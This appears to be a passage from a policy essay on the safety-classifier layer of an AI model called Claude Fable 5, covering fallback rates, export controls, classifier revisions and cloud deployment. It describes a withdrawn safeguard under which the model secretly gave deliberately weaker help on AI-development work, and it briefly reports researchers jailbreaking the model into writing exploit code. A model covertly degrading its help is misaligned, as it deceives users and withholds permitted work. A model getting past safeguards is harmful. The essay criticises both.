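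A session can contain many requests, so classifiers that trigger in 5 percent of sessions may flag a much smaller share of requests. Suppose every session has 20 requests and each is equally likely to trigger a classifier. If 5 percent of sessions include at least one fallback, the classifiers flag about 0.26 percent of requests. The older model may answer a larger share of requests than that, because the conversation stays on it after a switch.

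The 5 percent is also an average over everyone, so virologists probably had a far higher rate. The figure describes the classifiers as they were in early June, and Anthropic has since made them stricter for coding and looser for biology.

### The limit that users couldn't see

Fable's fourth safeguard worked differently for the first days after launch. When it detected work on building advanced language models, Fable kept answering but gave deliberately weaker help without telling the user. The original system card, quoted at length in Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, mentions three possible methods: changing the prompt, adding numbers to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction, or fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

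Secrecy makes a false positive much more harmful. A researcher whose training program keeps failing might spend a week looking for her own mistake when a safeguard caused the bad advice. She also wouldn't know to report the error, and Anthropic relies on such reports to make its classifiers more accurate.

The passage was in a 319-page document, but AI researchers found it within hours. Goldman (2026) collected their reactions in the Fortune article *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the secret loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier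 research while hindering everyone else.

Anthropic said it worried that Fable would help other developers build equally dangerous models without comparable safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a classifier would also stop companies willing to ignore the terms. This is a coherent reason for a limit, though the limit also suits Anthropic commercially. The revised system card still uses the term "competitive use safeguards" for these restrictions in a heading. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi's commentary as posted on the forum LessWrong, accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to restrict such work but calls the secrecy a serious mistake.

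Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Fortune. Anthropic would now visibly route flagged requests to an Opus model, as it did for the other subjects. The company warned that users might get more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

The change addresses Lambert's complaint about secrecy but not Howard's about unequal access. The safeguard remains, and the system card describes Anthropic's staff using Mythos 5 in their AI research. If they work without the safeguard, the arrangement fails the common-reliance test drawn from cable television.

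### Withdrawn in June, back in July

On 12 June, three days after the launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes it as an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular company. The firm considers it unprecedented for the government to apply export controls to AI models and access to them.

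The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone that day.

The public explanation for the order comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which says that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models and found that even its small Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the classifiers failed, but attackers gained nothing they couldn't already get from another model.

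Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all releases of advanced models if the same standard applied to everyone. The company agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. The process in this case was quick. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the controls and that the law didn't require them to.

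The department first eased the controls on Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. On 26 June it let a list of named organisations use the model without a licence. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department said that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In his announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the risks of the technology reaching the wrong hands. His letter said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them, and to work with the government, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos,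 Fable*.

Anthropic says it will give government testers early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary standard for the industry.

Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained in close cooperation with the government. It blocks the jailbreak technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed nothing dangerous, but the classifier added in response also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

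If thousands of companies had to use the same safety layer, a similar order could shut down all their products at once. Officials would need to know in advance which jailbreaks are serious enough to justify that. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, and how easy it is to use and to find. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. But a developer has an interest in a low score, so someone else should do the scoring.

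### Fewer false positives, or a narrower rule?

In early August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent in Anthropic's testing. Anthropic didn't publish the rates before and after the update, so a nurse's chance of a fallback might have dropped from 60 percent to 9 percent or from 10 percent to 1.5 percent.

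Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's policy, or "constitution", to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier. Fable could now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and learn biology, and it could do more for doctors and nurses. It still handed off requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic said this made Fable unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

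Anthropic uses captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, as an example of why such requests are hard to judge. To develop it, scientists had to isolate the parts of a snake's venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash.

Anthropic says that waiting for the better classifier would have delayed Fable's release by weeks or months for everyone, including the many people who never ask about biology. That is a reasonable defence of a temporary filter, and the update came within two months. It would be a weaker defence of a filter required by law, because biologists couldn't count on anyone to fix it so quickly.

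The 85 percent figure doesn't measure how many harmful requests the classifier misses. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use requests, but gives no rate. A classifier can trigger fewer fallbacks because it has become more accurate or because its owner has narrowed the list of forbidden subjects. Anthropic seems to have done some of both in cybersecurity. It reported 60 percent fewer false positives with Fable 5.1, and said this was partly because the model was now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. A certifier would have to test the old and new versions on the same requests, under the same policy, to know whether the classifier itself had improved.

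Anthropic also now sends the biology requests that are still flagged to Claude Opus 5, which is better at biology than Opus 4.8, so users lose less capability when the fallback happens. Flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8.

But some mistaken blocks became more expensive for customers. At launch, customers didn't pay for a request that the classifiers stopped before the model had written anything. By September, Anthropic was charging for these requests if the classifiers for biology, distillation or advanced AI development had stopped them. It said this would disrupt coordinated attacks, and that false positives were rarest in these categories. A customer whose harmless question about enzymes triggers the biology classifier pays for the blocked request and again for Opus to answer the question.

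### Access for professionals

Professionals can apply for looser safeguards through two programmes. The Cyber Verification Program is for applicants with a legitimate defensive purpose. The Life Sciences Verification Program covers internal research and development at organisations that do legitimate life sciences research, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. That help page doesn't list the evidence applicants must supply, so a small laboratory can't tell from the page whether it is likely to qualify.

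The conditions resemble DNA companies' checks on their customers. A university or drug company can easily show that it does research, but an independent researcher or a patient studying her own disease has no organisation to verify. Anthropic's test at least concerns what the applicant does, unlike Microsoft's rule for Azure.

Approved users can be given a model with only part of the layer removed. When Anthropic first described its plans for biologists, it said they would get Fable with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cybersecurity safeguards still on. A vaccine researcher doesn't need help with hacking, and someone who stole her account couldn't use it for that.

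Demand for such programmes will probably grow, because Anthropic has begun putting similar classifiers on cheaper models. For example, some biology requests to Opus 5.5 go to Opus 5 instead. As ordinary models improve, these classifiers will restrict more professionals' work.

### The same model on different clouds

Anthropic's safety layer stays on when Fable runs on other companies' clouds, but it doesn't always include the fallback to Opus. Anthropic's own apps switch to Opus by default, while companies that build on the model through a programming interface get a refusal unless they set up a fallback themselves.

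*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) described developers' options on launch day. On Anthropic's interface, and on a version of its platform offered through AWS, developers could add a line to each request so that Anthropic's servers would retry it with Opus 4.8 if it was blocked. On Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry, developers had to run the retry in their own programs, using code that Anthropic supplied.

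Suppose the parcel company uses Fable through Bedrock, and a customer asks whether she can post a blood sample. If the biology classifier flags the question, Opus answers instead, but only if the company has set up that fallback. Otherwise she gets no answer. A company can easily miss this, because the interface reports a blocked request as a technically successful response, and the program has to look inside the response to find the refusal. Bricken and colleagues also warn that no setting turns on the fallback for a whole account. A company could set it up for new messages and forget the "try again" button.

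If a deployer forgets to set up the fallback, its product gets worse but no less safe, because the classifier has already stopped Fable from answering. The developer controls the check and deployers choose only what happens to customers afterwards, which is a sensible division of work for a common layer. The response can also show which classifier was responsible, such as cybersecurity or biology, so deployers get more help in explaining a refusal than Apple gives app makers.

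At launch, Anthropic required that all prompts and answers be stored for 30 days on every host, so that it could investigate attacks spread over many requests. This would be a problem for a hospital or law firm that can't let a supplier keep its data, even if no classifier ever flagged its work. Anthropic later announced a system that keeps the data in storage the customer controls, and let eligible customers go without retention until that system was ready.

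Cloud customers also waited longer for changes. Fable returned to Anthropic's apps and its own platform on 1 July, while Anthropic promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible". Anthropic's help page shows a similar order for the August biology classifier, listing 6 August for its apps and its own platform and "to follow" for the outside clouds. That entry remained after the page was revised in September or later, though Anthropic may have neglected to update it.

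Companies that built on Anthropic's own platform got the update at the same time as Anthropic's apps, as common reliance would require, but cloud customers didn't. For a time, a health company on Bedrock could therefore have had far more fallbacks than a competitor using the same model directly from Anthropic. The delay may have a good technical reason, since each cloud has its own systems to update and test. A regulator could allow for that by setting a maximum time between the first host's update and the last's.
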